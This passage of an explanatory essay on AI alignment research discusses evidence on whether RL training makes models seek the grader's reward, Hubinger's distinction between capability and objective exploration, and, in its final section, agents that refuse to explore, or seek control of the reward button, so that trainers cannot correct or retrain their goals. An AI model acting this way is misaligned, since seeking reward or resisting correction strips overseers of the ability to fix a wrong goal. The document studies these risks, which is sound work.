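Højmark and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, like the agent that collects blueberries. Their evidence of a rise during training comes from one run and mostly short programming tasks, and the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. Olmo may be different, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could also mean that the documents hadn't worked well.

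The effect may depend on how varied the training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model has a separate habit for each kind of task. Each habit starts with a strength of 100, and the model's tendency to reason about the grader starts with a strength of 1. Each block of practice rewards both the habit for that task and the reasoning about the grader, which doubles the strength of each. After ten blocks on one kind of task, the habit is still 100 times as strong as the reasoning. If the ten blocks cover ten kinds of task, each habit doubles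 only once, to 200, while the reasoning doubles ten times, to 1,024.

*Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model, in which enough variety in the tasks let reward-seeking win even when it started out very rare. Turner also conceded in 2022 that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward. But doing what the user asks also works across many tasks, so it can benefit from variety in the same way. The prediction therefore doesn't settle which general strategy will win, and training can't strengthen reasoning about the grader in a model that never does it.

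### Exploring for a goal or questioning it

Even an agent with no interest in reward may fail to explore in the way its designers need. The researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2019 that an agent explores to serve the goal it already has, not to find out whether that goal is wrong. In his example, the designers want an agent to reach the end of a maze, but it has learned to look for a green arrow. In a larger maze, where the arrow is not at the end, exploring helps the agent find the arrow, but it has no reason to try both places to see which one the designers meant.

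Hubinger called the first kind *capability exploration* and the second *objective exploration*. An agent that does only capability exploration gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

A confident agent won't check what its designers want, because it expects the information to have no value. Suppose reaching the right place is worth 1 and asking the designers first subtracts 0.1. An agent that is certain they want the arrow expects 1 if it goes straight there and 0.9 if it asks. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance they want the arrow and a 40% chance they want the end of the maze expects 0.6 if it goes straight to the arrow and 0.9 if it asks. A commenter suggested giving agents this kind of uncertainty about their goals. Hubinger agreed that this could work in principle, but thought it was unclear how to build such an agent, how to verify that one had succeeded, or how to choose the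 right uncertainty.

Trying different actions isn't enough to correct a goal if several motives lead to the same action. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space* distinguishes exploring different actions during training from exploring different motives for them. A model that keeps a promise because it values honesty can earn the same reward as one that keeps it to please the grader, so the reward doesn't favor the honest motive over the other.

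The same commenter objected to discussing this under the name "safe exploration", which usually includes avoiding accidents. Better information can prevent an accident such as a robot falling down a stairwell it didn't know about. But if a robot knowingly harms people while gathering information for a bad goal, its goal needs to change, and better information could make it more dangerous.

The commenter also distinguished two kinds of exploration by when they are useful. In *within-episode exploration*, the policy gathers information it can use in the same run. For example, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, would check a monster's health, which varied from game to game. In *across-episode exploration*, the agent tries something in one run so that training can improve its policy for later ones. An agent that optimizes only for the current run gains nothing from this,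 so designers have to add it, for instance through random actions or bonuses. A robot with the wrong goal can decline to explore within an episode, but epsilon-greedy will still make it take random actions.

Hubinger accepted the distinction, and proposed defining safe exploration as the problem of making across-episode exploration less harmful. But the distinction may not last. A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym expected episodes to become obsolete, since people learn without them. Policy-gradient methods already blur the distinction, because they sample the actions they try during training from the policy's own probabilities. If an agent makes an action extremely unlikely, its result will rarely show up in training, so the agent can in effect refuse to explore across episodes too.

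### When the goal is wrong

A robot that cares about deliveries protects a goal its designers wanted when it refuses to press the button. The CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of getting the coin. It couldn't foresee that training might change its goal, but an agent that could might have avoided the coin to keep its trainers from changing that goal. Like the person who declines cocaine, such an agent would be protecting what it cared about, but its designers would lose the experience they needed to correct it.

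An agent could do more than refuse to explore. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want control of the reward button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. That control would protect a good goal from accidental rewards, but it would also stop people from correcting a bad one. If designers wait until the agent understands the button, it may also understand retraining well enough to resist it, so they would have to check its goals before then.
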